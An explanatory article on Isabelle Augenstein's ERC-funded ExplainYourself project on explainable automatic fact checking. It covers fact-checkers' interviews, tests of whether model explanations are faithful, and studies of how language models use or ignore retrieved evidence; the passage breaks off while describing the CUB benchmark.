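# ExplainYourself: Isabelle Augenstein's ERC project on explainable fact checking

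## What is ExplainYourself, and what do fact-checkers want explained?

ExplainYourself is a five-year research project at the University of Copenhagen on automatic fact checking, which means using a machine learning model to judge whether a claim is true, usually from evidence the system has retrieved. Its formal title is "Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking". The computer scientist Isabelle Augenstein leads the project with funding from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's body for supporting basic research. Systems that label claims true or false existed well before the project began. Augenstein's group is working on the harder problem of getting such a system to give reasons for its verdict and making sure that the verdict is actually based on those reasons.

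Fact checking began in journalism and became a separate practice only in roughly the last twenty years. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study from the project, cites a count of 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024, by which time growth had stalled. The usual argument for automation is that there is too much to check. Augenstein pointed out in her thesis, *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), that journalists cannot check hundreds of millions of Twitter posts a day. Much of the project grew out of that thesis.

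### One claim, from choice to explanation

Suppose someone claims, "Bus fares in our town have doubled since Mayor Holm took office in 2019." A system of the kind Augenstein describes first decides whether to check this at all. It has to separate claims from opinions, such as "the buses are a disgrace", and then pick out the claims worth checking. That choice depends on who is asking, so a political desk and a celebrity gossip site will choose differently. The bus claim is an easy pick because it concerns numbers and few people would accept it without looking them up.

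Next, the system searches for documents and ranks them by relevance. Suppose it finds the bus company's 2019 price list, with a single ticket at 20 kroner; the current list, with the same ticket at 30 kroner; and a newspaper article in which an opposition councillor complains that fares have doubled.

Many systems then label each document as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral, a step known as stance detection. This is difficult even in this small example. The newspaper article agrees with the claim, but neither price list disagrees with it on its own, because one price cannot show a rise. The lists count against the claim only when combined with each other and with the knowledge that twice 20 is 40.

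Finally, the model gives a verdict, which is a label such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. Given these documents, the right label is "refuted". Augenstein stresses that such a verdict holds only relative to the documents the system had. If the price of a monthly pass really did double, but the company never put the new price online in a machine-readable form, the model cannot detect that this information is missing. Somebody has to check how the model reached its verdict, and for that they need an explanation.

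Explanations come in several forms. A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that mattered most to the verdict. For the bus claim, these might be "doubled", "20 kroner" and "30 kroner". A natural language explanation gives reasons in free text, for example that a single ticket rose from 20 to 30 kroner, or 50%. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It might double the 2019 price, compare the result with today's price and then give the verdict.

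Any of these explanations can be true and still misdescribe how the model reached its verdict. The thesis gives the example of a model whose training data mentions certain people only in false claims. It will very likely learn to answer "false" whenever their names appear. Suppose this has happened with Mayor Holm. The verdict on the bus claim is right and the sentence about 20 and 30 kroner is true, but the model based its verdict only on the mayor's name. The sentence is plausible, meaning that a person would find it coherent and convincing, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not match the process by which the model reached its answer. Nobody would notice the problem until the model labelled a true claim about the mayor "false".

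Utility is a separate property that measures how much an explanation helps its user do a task, such as spotting a wrong verdict. The explanations "Official prices contradict the claim" and "a single ticket rose from 20 to 30 kroner" could be equally faithful, but only the second prompts an editor to ask about monthly passes, because it mentions single tickets.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) write in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* that earlier work on free-text explanations often looked only at plausibility. Faithfulness is much harder to measure because a model's true reasons are usually unknown. Existing tests for highlights don't work on free text, which often contains words that aren't in the input, so the team had to devise its own.

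### The grant and the thesis behind it

Augenstein won the grant in the ERC's 2022 call for Starting Grants, which fund researchers two to seven years past their doctorate. The university network UNICA (2022) counted 408 winners in that call, sharing €636 million, an average of about €1.56 million each. The project began on 1 September 2023, as Augenstein's research group, CopeNLU, announced at the time. Augenstein's *Curriculum Vitae* gives its end date as September 2028 and lists four doctoral students (Jingyi Sun, Haeun Yu, Sekh Mainul Islam and Jean Seo) and two postdoctoral researchers (Greta Warren and Yoonna Jang). Pepa Atanasova, who wrote several of the group's earlier papers on explanation, co-supervises doctoral students. The team grew in stages. A recruitment notice from CopeNLU (2023) mentions two doctoral students and a postdoc already hired, and ELLIS's *PhD fellowship in Explainable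 Natural Language Understanding* advertised another place for spring 2026.

Augenstein has been a full professor at the University of Copenhagen since October 2022. She led the computer science department's natural language processing section for five years before becoming the department's deputy head for research in May 2026. She has also been deputy chair of the university's UCPH AI since November 2025.

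The proposal makes two criticisms of earlier methods. The main one, in the summary published on the EU's research database (CORDIS, *Automatically predicting what's a fact and what's not*), is that existing methods reduce explanation to highlighting the right passage. The proposal calls this a good first step, but a fact-checking model has to combine the claim with several documents and with common-sense knowledge, and a highlight does not show how it did so. In the bus example, highlighting "20 kroner" and "30 kroner" is equally consistent with a model that compared the two prices and one that merely learned to refute claims when the evidence is full of numbers.

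The other complaint is that existing methods cannot adapt their explanations to users' different needs. A fact-checker may want to know which sources the system searched, a newspaper reader may want one clear sentence, and a developer would want to know about the mayor's name. Augenstein promised methods that reflect more accurately how models decide and that are useful to different groups of people. She also expected the methods to work for other tasks that require a lot of knowledge, such as question answering.

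One method may not be able to produce explanations that are both faithful to the model and useful to fact-checkers. A journalist might have no use for a fully faithful account of what happens inside a neural network, and might like one that leaves out most of what happened.

Much of this already appeared in Augenstein's 2021 thesis, a *doktordisputats*, which researchers write for a Danish higher doctorate well after their PhD. The thesis collects ten papers from 2016 to 2020, mostly on claim detection, stance and verdicts, and offers, in the words of its abstract, "some first solutions" for explanation. For one paper, the researchers compared methods of producing highlights and found that they gave very different explanations. They had to use related tasks because no fact-checking dataset yet existed in which people had marked the important passages.

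For another paper, they trained a model to write explanations in free text, in a setting the thesis describes as simplified. The model learned to summarise a long article that a journalist had already written about the claim while also predicting the verdict, so it is little help with claims no journalist has looked at yet. Augenstein wrote that the text would ideally come straight from the model's internal layers, which she considered extremely challenging. The next steps listed in the thesis include developing explanations that cover both the individual verdict and the model as a whole, and finding ways to use them in human decisions.

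### What ten fact-checkers asked for

Earlier lists of what makes a good fact-checking explanation came from the people who build the systems. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed in June and July 2024 ten professionals who would use those systems. Three were from Poland, one each was from Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India, and one works across Ireland and the United States. Five were women and five were men, with between two and twelve years of experience. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. Each talked for about an hour over Zoom and took the interviewer through a claim they had worked on recently.

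The fact-checkers worked in similar ways. They find claims in trending posts and through tip lines, which matter most for private messaging services such as WhatsApp. Then they look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics, the supposed speaker or the original video. A Ukrainian journalist avoids citing news articles because the media add interpretation. For the bus claim, they would check the price lists and give little weight to the councillor's quote in the newspaper. Automated systems tend to rely instead on Wikipedia, news articles or existing fact-checks, partly because raw material in several kinds of media is harder to process.

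Fact-checkers usually decide on a verdict as a group. At one Polish organisation everyone on the team has to agree before an article goes out, and the American journalist recalled redoing the fact-check of a single story about seven times as the drafts changed. Several interviewees found it hard to say how they reach a decision, and one called it instinct. They also admitted that their research can be chaotic and that the published explanation leaves out some of the steps. Asking a model for a complete account of its reasoning therefore sets a standard that people do not always meet either.

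All ten had some experience with AI tools, though each tool did one narrow job. Six used software that watches social media or live debates for claims worth checking, and they were mostly happy with it. Some used tools to work out where a photograph was taken or whether a Twitter account was a bot. Chatbots had a worse reputation for finding evidence. The Ukrainian journalist's team asked ChatGPT about Ukrainian public figures and got wrong answers, but a Polish director found ChatGPT useful for asking questions about long documents he had uploaded. Several ran suspected deepfakes through more than one detector and compared the results.

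Some of the better tools were too expensive, but free tools had the advantage that readers could use them to repeat the check. Language was a bigger obstacle. The Nigerian journalist said that most tools could not understand African accents in English, and interviewees who worked in other languages found many tools unreliable or useless.

What they wanted explained changed with the stage of the work:

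| Stage | What they used AI tools for | What they wanted explained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims | Monitoring social media, filtering and ranking claims | Search keywords, and which features made a claim stand out |
| Retrieving evidence | Background research, locating images, recognising faces, detecting bots | Terms searched, sources checked, and why a source is relevant and credible |
| Reaching a verdict | Detecting synthetic media and misinformation | Evidence used, the path of reasoning, and where the uncertainty comes from |
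| Writing up | Copy editing, summarising, drafting text | Search terms, how to repeat the check, and detail suited to the verdict and context |

At the first stage, most of the fact-checkers did not much care how the tools worked, because a bad suggestion does little harm when other tools and colleagues will turn up more claims. The Nigerian journalist had nonetheless watched a debate-monitoring tool made by the British organisation Full Fact and guessed that it picked out superlatives and sentences with figures in them.

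The fact-checkers demanded much more from explanations of verdicts. They wanted evidence they could check themselves, such as a passage in a document or the exact second of a video where the lips move wrongly. One Polish fact-checker added that she could show such a clip to her readers. Many detectors give a confidence percentage, but several interviewees didn't know how to use it. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said a number alone would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for instance that the key report came from a scientist who has often had papers retracted.

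The fact-checkers also wanted to know how the system had worked, explained in terms of their own work. The American journalist remembered a tool whose makers had linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She appreciated their openness but thought no journalist would understand the paper. She would have preferred to read that the tool had searched a politician's tweets from the past twelve months and narrowed them down by certain keywords. Seven of the ten also asked about a tool's origins, especially its training data, so that they could guess where it would be weak.

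The interviewees disagreed about faithfulness. Three said they would welcome explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if the tool did not really work that way inside. The American journalist worried that such a tool might be making up its method. In Warren and colleagues' tally of themes, three interviewees raised faithfulness, compared with nine each for being able to verify an explanation and being able to replicate the check. This is slightly awkward for a project that puts faithfulness at its centre. Faithfulness still matters, because a list of search steps that the system never carried out would mislead anyone trying to repeat them. But the tally suggests that fact-checkers care about faithfulness mainly as a means of checking the answer, and would probably not sit through a faithful explanation that gave them nothing to check.

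Ten people is a small sample. The researchers had trouble recruiting in a busy election season, with more than 200 spurious sign-ups and 31 genuine ones. They argue that fact-checkers work in similar ways around the world, and that no new themes came up after the eighth interview. But all the interviews were in English, and the findings rest on what people said about their own work. The tools have also changed since mid-2024, so the complaints about accuracy will have dated faster than the wish for steps a reader can repeat. Interviews show what people ask for, which may differ from what helps them catch a wrong verdict. The project later used experiments to study what does help.

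### The first half of the project

The official progress report, CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking*, covers 1 September 2023 to 28 February 2026, half of the grant's five years. It lists new methods for learning the relationships between a claim and several evidence documents, and methods for measuring how faithful the resulting explanations are. It also identifies a core difficulty that the 2022 summary did not mention: language models handle knowledge conflicts poorly. These conflicts occur when the evidence the models are given contradicts what they learned in training, for example because a fact has changed. The team has collected datasets to test for this.

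The report also draws on the interviews but simplifies them, presenting the lack of explanations, including explanations of how certain a tool is and why, as the main gap in fact-checkers' tools. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues describe poor performance outside English as perhaps the biggest barrier to using tools. Better explanations would do little to solve that problem, for example when software cannot transcribe a journalist's accent.

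According to the project's original summary, no existing method "aims to" illuminate how a model combines claim, evidence and common sense. The progress report changes this to "succeeds in", which shows how far the team thinks there is to go. The remaining work includes getting models to use the right kind of knowledge in each situation, faithfully explaining how certain a model is at each part of its reasoning, and studying users other than professional fact-checkers. The project therefore has the most left to do on its promise to serve diverse groups of users.

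The publication list in CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking* is best treated as a record of related work by Augenstein and her collaborators, rather than of what the grant produced, because other funders paid for some of it. Some of the 19 entries are not closely related to explainable fact checking, such as a paper on how well language models write persuasive text. The list also includes *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, which came out in July 2023, two months before the project started. In its acknowledgements, Atanasova and colleagues thank the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, a Danish grant that Augenstein already held and several other funders, but do not mention ExplainYourself. *Show Me the Work* acknowledges both the ERC grant and funding from the Pioneer Centre for AI in Denmark.

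Two grants from the Independent Research Fund Denmark extend the research from September 2026. "Human-Centered Explainable Retrieval-Augmented LLMs" runs to August 2030 and is co-led by Irina Shklovski, who co-wrote the interview study. It deals with large language models that receive retrieved documents but may ignore them, and one of its aims is to let physicians justify what a model has generated. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *Can AI understand culture, biology and irony?*, and the fund both list the grant at DKK 7,196,132, which the fund says is subject to an administrative review. The other grant, which Augenstein lists as running to March 2030, is for "A Mechanistic Framework to Mitigating the Susceptibility of LLMs to Learning False Information".

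## How can one tell whether an explanation matches what the model did?

Nobody knows a model's true reasons, so researchers cannot compare an explanation with them directly. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't help, because the raters don't know those reasons either. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, usually by changing part of the input and checking whether the explanation changes in line with the verdict.

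### Two tests for free-text explanations

Atanasova and colleagues devised two tests of this kind. In the counterfactual test, they insert a word or short phrase into the input and look for cases where this changes the model's answer. Nothing else in the input has changed, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention at least one of the inserted words.

One of their examples comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The task resembles fact checking, with the first sentence as the evidence and the second as the claim. In the example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A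 tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", failed the test because it didn't mention the colour.

The same test could expose the model from the bus example that learned to answer "false" whenever a claim contains Mayor Holm's name. A tester could add the words "under Mayor Holm" to the true claim that bus fares have risen since 2019. If the verdict changes to "false" but the explanation still mentions only ticket prices, it has left out the name that changed the verdict.

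In the input reconstruction test, the researchers build a new input from the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. In one dataset, the model has to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it correctly picked the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." The researchers then replaced the giraffe sentence with that explanation. This time the model picked "Monkeys have short necks", its own explanation, as the sentence that goes against common sense.

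Atanasova and colleagues ran the tests in 2023 on T5-base, a small language model by today's standards. The four arrangements they tried differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation took the answer into account. To find words to insert, they trained another copy of T5 to suggest ones that might flip the answer, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. The table gives the share of all test examples with a failed explanation, from the lowest to the highest of the four arrangements.

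| Dataset | Task | Counterfactual test | Input reconstruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 31–37% | 8–10% |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 49–59% | Not possible |
| ComVE | Picking the sentence that defies common sense | 43–52% | 23–40% |

No arrangement was consistently more faithful than the others. The low reconstruction figures for e-SNLI make the explanations look slightly better than they were, because the researchers could rebuild an input for only 39% to 45% of the examples. Among those, between 17% and 24% of the explanations failed. The paper's text gives a maximum failure rate of 14% across all e-SNLI examples, but the highest figure in its results table is 9.7%. The researchers could not build new questions from the CoS-E explanations, which had no regular form.

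The counterfactual figures need more careful interpretation because the researchers tried several insertions at several places in each example and counted the example as a failure if any one of them failed. More attempts would have found more failures. The figures therefore measure how often repeated attempts find an unfaithful explanation, and the chance that any given explanation is unfaithful could be quite different.

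### What can a test like this establish?

An explanation that fails this test may still be partly right. Suppose the bus claim is changed to say that fares have "reportedly" doubled. The model's verdict switches to "supported", and its explanation is that a councillor complained about fares doubling. The explanation fails because it doesn't contain "reportedly", but the word may have changed the verdict by making the model rely on the newspaper article, which the explanation does mention. Atanasova and colleagues presumed that such cases are rare but did not investigate them. They did check 800 examples for explanations that paraphrased the inserted words, and found none.

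Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue more basically that these tests only compare what goes into a model with what comes out, so they measure whether the model is consistent with itself. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could work out its answer in one way and write its explanation in another, and the two might still agree every time somebody checks.

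They also compared the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The results varied widely between tests. For one version of Llama 2 on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 0% or 100% on most of the chain-of-thought tests because edits hardly affected its answers, which is a poor reason to call a model faithful or unfaithful.

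Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure called CC-SHAP, which requires no specially edited inputs. It hides words in the input in many combinations to estimate how much each word contributes to an output. CC-SHAP calculates these estimates, called Shapley values, separately for the answer and the explanation, then compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. If the model's answer depended on the mayor's name and its explanation depended on the ticket prices, the score would be low. CC-SHAP took about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank still consider it a measure of self-consistency, though one that comes somewhat closer to the model's inner workings.

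In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Heess and colleagues defend the word "faithfulness". They argue that if inserting a word shifts the model's output, this reveals something true about how the model reaches its answers, so it is fair to ask whether the explanation reflects it. They add that looking inside a model is no guarantee either. One method for inferring what a model "knows" from its internal activity later turned out to pick up unrelated features in many cases.

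This defence seems right when an explanation fails the test. If an explanation leaves out a word that changed the answer, it has usually left out something its reader would want to know, whatever the test is called. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection matters when an explanation passes, because an explanation can pass for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

Siegel and colleagues found that a model can always pass the counterfactual test by copying its whole input into the explanation, because the copy will include the inserted word. They also noticed that the test measures only whether the top answer changes. It therefore counts an insertion as important if it moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%.

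Their version of the test fixes both problems by measuring how far the probabilities move. For each insertion, they add up the changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers, ignoring signs, and halve the total. In one example, a sentence describes a carriage pulled by four horses and the claim is that the horses are scrawny. Calling the horses "joyous" cut the probability of "neutral" from 75% to 5% and raised "contradiction" from 24% to 94%, a total shift of about 0.7. They then calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score near 1 means that explanations mention the words that matter and leave out those that don't, so copying every word into the explanation earns no credit.

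With the largest Llama 2 model, explanations for ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, did best on the original test, with only 24% of them failing when the answer changed, but worst on the new measure, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.41 for e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned almost any inserted word. An illogical explanation would still do well on the new measure if it happened to contain the right words.

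None of this shows whether a measure can tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. To test that, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that the singer Rihanna is a researcher or that she is a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so the researchers know which explanation belongs to which copy. A good measure should give the matching explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

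No measure reliably beat guessing across all four tasks and both models. On the fact-checking questions, a measure that replaces the chain of thought with dots picked the right explanation 82% of the time for a Qwen model but only 28% for a Gemma model. The random-word version of the counterfactual test scored zero on everything. That score overstates the test's failure, because a pass/fail test often gives both explanations the same result, and Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a miss. When they turned other pass/fail measures into graded scores, the results rose steeply, in one case from 3% to 75%. This supports Siegel and colleagues' decision to use probabilities, though Zaman and Srivastava did not try that version of the test. Some of the poor results may also come from the planting of false facts, which worked almost perfectly in the fact-checking task but often failed in a task about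 analogies.

Researchers still use self-consistency tests. In one, from *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), researchers edit an explanation to support a different answer, then show it to the model in a fresh session. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that always gives the answer its input supports would therefore get a perfect score.

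### Which highlights are best?

Highlight explanations are easier to test, because researchers can delete the highlighted words from the input. A highlight is comprehensive if deleting its words changes the model's answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it sees only those words.

According to the project's proposal, highlights don't show how a model combines a claim with its evidence. Some newer types of highlight partly address this by marking connections. Ordinary highlights mark single words, but one newer type marks pairs of words, one from the claim and one from the evidence, such as "doubled" and "30" in the bus example. Another marks pairs of phrases, such as "fares have doubled" and "single ticket 30 kroner". A pair shows that the model connected two things, but the reader still has to guess what the model did with them.

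In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which the ERC grant helped to fund, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared the three types of highlight. They used two small models, BERT and BART, and two datasets, including the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They produced each type with three techniques, which gave 12 comparisons. Phrases cover more words than single-word highlights, so the researchers kept the number of words equal to make the comparison fair.

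Single words were the most comprehensive in seven of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs never came first, probably because a readable phrase includes words that the model did not need. Phrase pairs did better on sufficiency, where they came first in seven comparisons, but on FEVER both kinds of pairs had trouble outperforming words picked at random. This is discouraging for fact checking, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the longer inputs are the cause.

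Phrase pairs were also closest to what people had marked as important, while single words often matched people's choices less well than random words did. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, as a stand-in for a person trying to understand it. Phrase pairs helped most in nine of the 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points on a 100-point accuracy score. They also measured how evenly importance was spread over the highlights, assuming that an explanation is easier to take in when a few highlights clearly matter most. Single words and phrase pairs scored about the same on this measure, and word pairs scored worse.

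The highlights that look most sensible to people thus contain less of what the model needed than some others do. A fact-checker would probably prefer the phrase pairs, and might miss something that mattered to the verdict. Sun and colleagues suggest combining the types. They did not test any of the types on human readers, so we don't know whether the phrase pairs would help a person as much as they helped the second model.

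### Putting highlights into words

If highlights are easier to test and free text is easier to read, one could use the highlights to steer the text. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a method called G-TEx to do this in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, again with partial funding from the ERC grant.

The researchers first train a model to give answers only, and extract the highlights from its attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others. Next they turn the highlights into a graph that links the important words to one another. They then insert an extra layer three-quarters of the way through the part of the model that reads the input, which passes information between the linked words. Finally, they train the whole model to produce an answer and an explanation together.

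Yuan and colleagues used the counterfactual test with random adjectives to see whether G-TEx helped. On e-SNLI, G-TEx with phrase pairs reduced the share of all examples with a failed explanation from 17.7% under ordinary training to 10.1% for the T5 model, and from 22.5% to 14.6% for BART. On ComVE, single-word highlights worked best, reducing failures from 69.0% to 57.5% for T5 and from 70.5% to 58.3% for BART. The ComVE result for BART is the "12.18%" improvement in the paper's abstract, which is a difference in percentage points.

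Adding just a list of the important words to the input helped less than adding the graph. With single-word highlights on e-SNLI, T5 failed on 14.7% of examples with the list and 11.1% with the graph. But on ComVE, T5 failed on about 76% to 77% of examples with either kind of highlighted pairs, which is worse than with no highlights. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the inputs. Every ComVE input begins with the same question, so connecting its two halves gives the model little information.

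There are two reasons to be cautious about the gains. First, the counterfactual test checks whether important words appear in the explanation, and G-TEx is designed to put them there, so one would expect it to do well on that test in particular. Second, the highlights come from the model that only gave answers, and the final model has had further training and may reach its answers differently. G-TEx also needs a model with a separate part for reading the input. Most of today's chatbots lack one, and adapting the method to them would take considerable work. The group has since used highlights to guide text in CLUE, a method for explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain.

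### Do measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness agree?

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can alter it and see how the answer is affected. They might cut it short, add a mistake or replace it with dots. If the model used the chain, each of these changes should make its original answer less likely. Rewording the chain without changing its meaning should not affect the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues call these measures contextual, because they change only the text the model works from. Parametric measures change the model itself. Researchers make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the chain, such as the fact that rest is good for health, and see whether the answer changes.

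Earlier studies had shown that the two kinds of measure can disagree about the same chain of thought. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on one measure and checked how the others changed. If all the measures captured the same property, improving one should improve the rest.

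Their method, FaithMATE, has a model write several chains of thought for each question and scores them on one measure. The researchers then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chains or to prefer them to the lowest-scoring ones. They did this with three models of four to eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about science and logic, using six measures in all. CC-SHAP was too slow for training, so they used it only for checking.

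The two kinds of measure were related. Training on a contextual measure improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases. Training on a parametric measure improved the contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. The contextual measures were less closely related to each other. Training on one of them improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Training models to react to added mistakes lowered their scores on the rewording measure in 8 of 12 cases. This may be because a model that has learned to change its answer when the chain changes also does so when only the wording is different.

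The gains were small, averaging 0.02 for the better training method on scales that run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. Merging two separately trained models worked much better on some measures. In one case it raised the score for cutting the chain short from 0.12 to 0.38, but made the model more sensitive to rewording. Accuracy rose by six to eight percentage points on average on the science questions and barely changed on the logic questions.

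A method that makes chains of thought "more faithful" on one measure may therefore make them less faithful on another. Sun and colleagues consider the parametric measure the better training target because its gains carried over more consistently. In fact checking, its weakness is that unlearning doesn't work well on numbers, because a model uses the same numbers everywhere. Testing whether the verdict on the bus fares depended on the step "twice 20 is 40" would mean suppressing numbers the model needs for many other things.

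Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the highlight comparison, G-TEx and FaithMATE papers and concludes that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for every task. The FaithMATE paper treats all six of its measures as stand-ins for faithfulness and does not claim that any is valid. Checking their validity would require knowing how a model's billions of parameters combine to produce one answer, and according to the paper, the tools to trace this do not yet exist.

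## Do models rely on the evidence, and do explanations help people check the verdict?

A fact-checking system retrieves evidence so that its verdict rests on more than what the model learned in training. But a model can ignore a document it is given, and an explanation that quotes the document can hide this.

Suppose the claim is "A single bus ticket in our town costs 20 kroner." This was true in 2019, but the price is now 30 kroner. A model trained mostly on older text may have the old price stored in its weights, as part of its parametric knowledge. Its contextual knowledge is the information in its input, here the current price list. A disagreement between the two is called a knowledge conflict. The correct verdict is "refuted", but a model that relies on its parametric knowledge will answer "supported".

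Conflicts can also occur within either kind of knowledge. If the fare has changed several times, the model may have learned several prices. The system may also retrieve both the current price list and an old one.

### Which facts are hard to correct?

Augenstein's group studied these conflicts in a series of papers that the ERC grant helped to fund. The first, *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), examines whether models that have learned conflicting answers are harder to correct with a document.

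The team couldn't search the models' training data for conflicting answers, so they used edits to Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata as a stand-in. They classed facts as static if nobody had edited them on Wikidata, and as temporal if they had more than one edit. Disputable facts came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, in places where one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back. The team filtered out likely vandalism and synonyms, and annotators checked the resulting questions.

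The dataset has 2,500 static, 2,495 temporal and 694 disputable questions. Each comes with two passages that give different answers. For static and temporal questions, one passage is from Wikipedia and the other is the same passage with the answer replaced by a similar but wrong one.

To measure conflict inside a model, the researchers had it answer each question ten times without a passage and grouped the answers by meaning. They calculated the semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out. The coherent persuasion score measures how far the passage moves the model's answers. They also counted how often a model switched to the passage's answer and how often it repeated its own. The table gives the range across three models of about seven billion parameters each (Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2).

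| Type of fact | Switched to the passage's answer | Repeated its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 61–78% | 5–7% |
| Temporal | 45–61% | 7–9% |
| Disputable | 60–64% | 6–9% |

All three models switched most often on static facts and least often on temporal ones. A fact-checking system should do the opposite, because a document that contradicts an unchanging fact is probably wrong, while a claim about something that changes, such as a bus fare, needs to be checked against the latest price list.

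For Llama-2 on the temporal questions, persuasion correlated most strongly with the number of edits, though still weakly (−0.27). It had almost no correlation with semantic entropy, so a model that gave many different answers was no easier to correct than one that kept giving the same answer.

Without a passage, the models rarely knew the answers. Llama-2 answered 13% of the static questions and 10% of the temporal ones correctly, and the other two models did slightly worse. Much of the "persuasion" was therefore a model taking from the passage an answer it hadn't known. The finding that changeable facts are harder to correct is also better supported than the explanation that conflicting memories are the cause, because Llama-2's semantic entropy was slightly lower for temporal facts than for static ones.

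In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham (2026) later investigated where four models store conflicting facts. The conflicts often arose in the final layers, and the models often resolved them there too. But interventions on the models' internals worked much less well on real conflicts than on artificial ones.

### What changes when the evidence is real?

Augenstein's group had already found a similar gap in how models use documents. Most earlier studies of knowledge conflicts used artificial evidence. The evidence in the CounterFact dataset is a single sentence built from a template, and language models wrote many of the passages in ConflictQA. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared these datasets with real claims and documents from the web.

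Their dataset, DRUID, contains 1,329 English-language claims that professional fact-checkers had already checked, from sources that cover the United States, Northern Ireland, India and Sri Lanka, among other places. For each claim, the researchers took the summary of the original fact-check and added up to four passages from Google and Bing results, which produced 5,490 claim-passage pairs. Two crowdworkers labelled each pair for whether the passage was relevant and whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did not settle it. About half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear stance or contained too little information, and the artificial datasets have no such passages.

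The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B and an older model, Pythia 6.9B, whether each claim was true, first without the evidence and then with it. The models could answer "True", "False" or "None". The researchers measured the effect of the evidence with a score they devised, called ACU, which expresses each change in probability as a share of the largest change possible.

Suppose a model gives the claim that bus fares doubled a 50% chance of being "True", 30% of being "False" and 20% for "None". After it receives the price lists, which refute the claim, it gives "True" 20%, "False" 65% and "None" 15%. "False" has risen by 35 of a possible 70 points, or 0.5. "True" has lost 30 of its 50 points, or 0.6, and "None" has lost 5 of its 20, or 0.25. All three changes are in the right direction, so they count as positive, and the ACU is their average, 0.45. The maximum is 1, and a negative score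 means the model moved away from what the evidence supports.

On the artificial datasets, the models used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and they often moved away from the refuting evidence. They rarely moved away from it on DRUID, but they also used supporting evidence less there. Hagström and colleagues suggest that the artificial text caused some of the earlier results. CounterFact's sentences are so odd that they were hard for the models to predict. An earlier version of Llama wrote ConflictQA's claims, and ChatGPT wrote some of its evidence.

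Conflicts with the model's memory were also less common in DRUID than in CounterFact. For Llama, supporting evidence contradicted the model's original answer in 58% of cases in DRUID and 97% in CounterFact. Even 58% is too high to fit the paper's introduction, which describes such conflicts as rare in retrieved data.

No single feature of a passage, such as its length or similarity to the claim, explained much about whether the models used it. Its origin was more informative, as both models used refuting evidence more when it came from a fact-checking website, perhaps because such articles discuss the claim directly and assertively. Fact-checking articles are not much help with a new claim that nobody has checked yet, and professional fact-checkers prefer primary sources.

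### Do techniques for improving the use of evidence work?

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven of the many techniques researchers have proposed for making models use documents better, testing them on 11 models ranging from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. One technique retrains the model and another rewords the prompt. A third has the model judge separately whether the document is relevant and whether its answer follows the document. The other four suppress some attention heads, the parts of a model that produce its attention weights, or adjust the probabilities of the model's output words.

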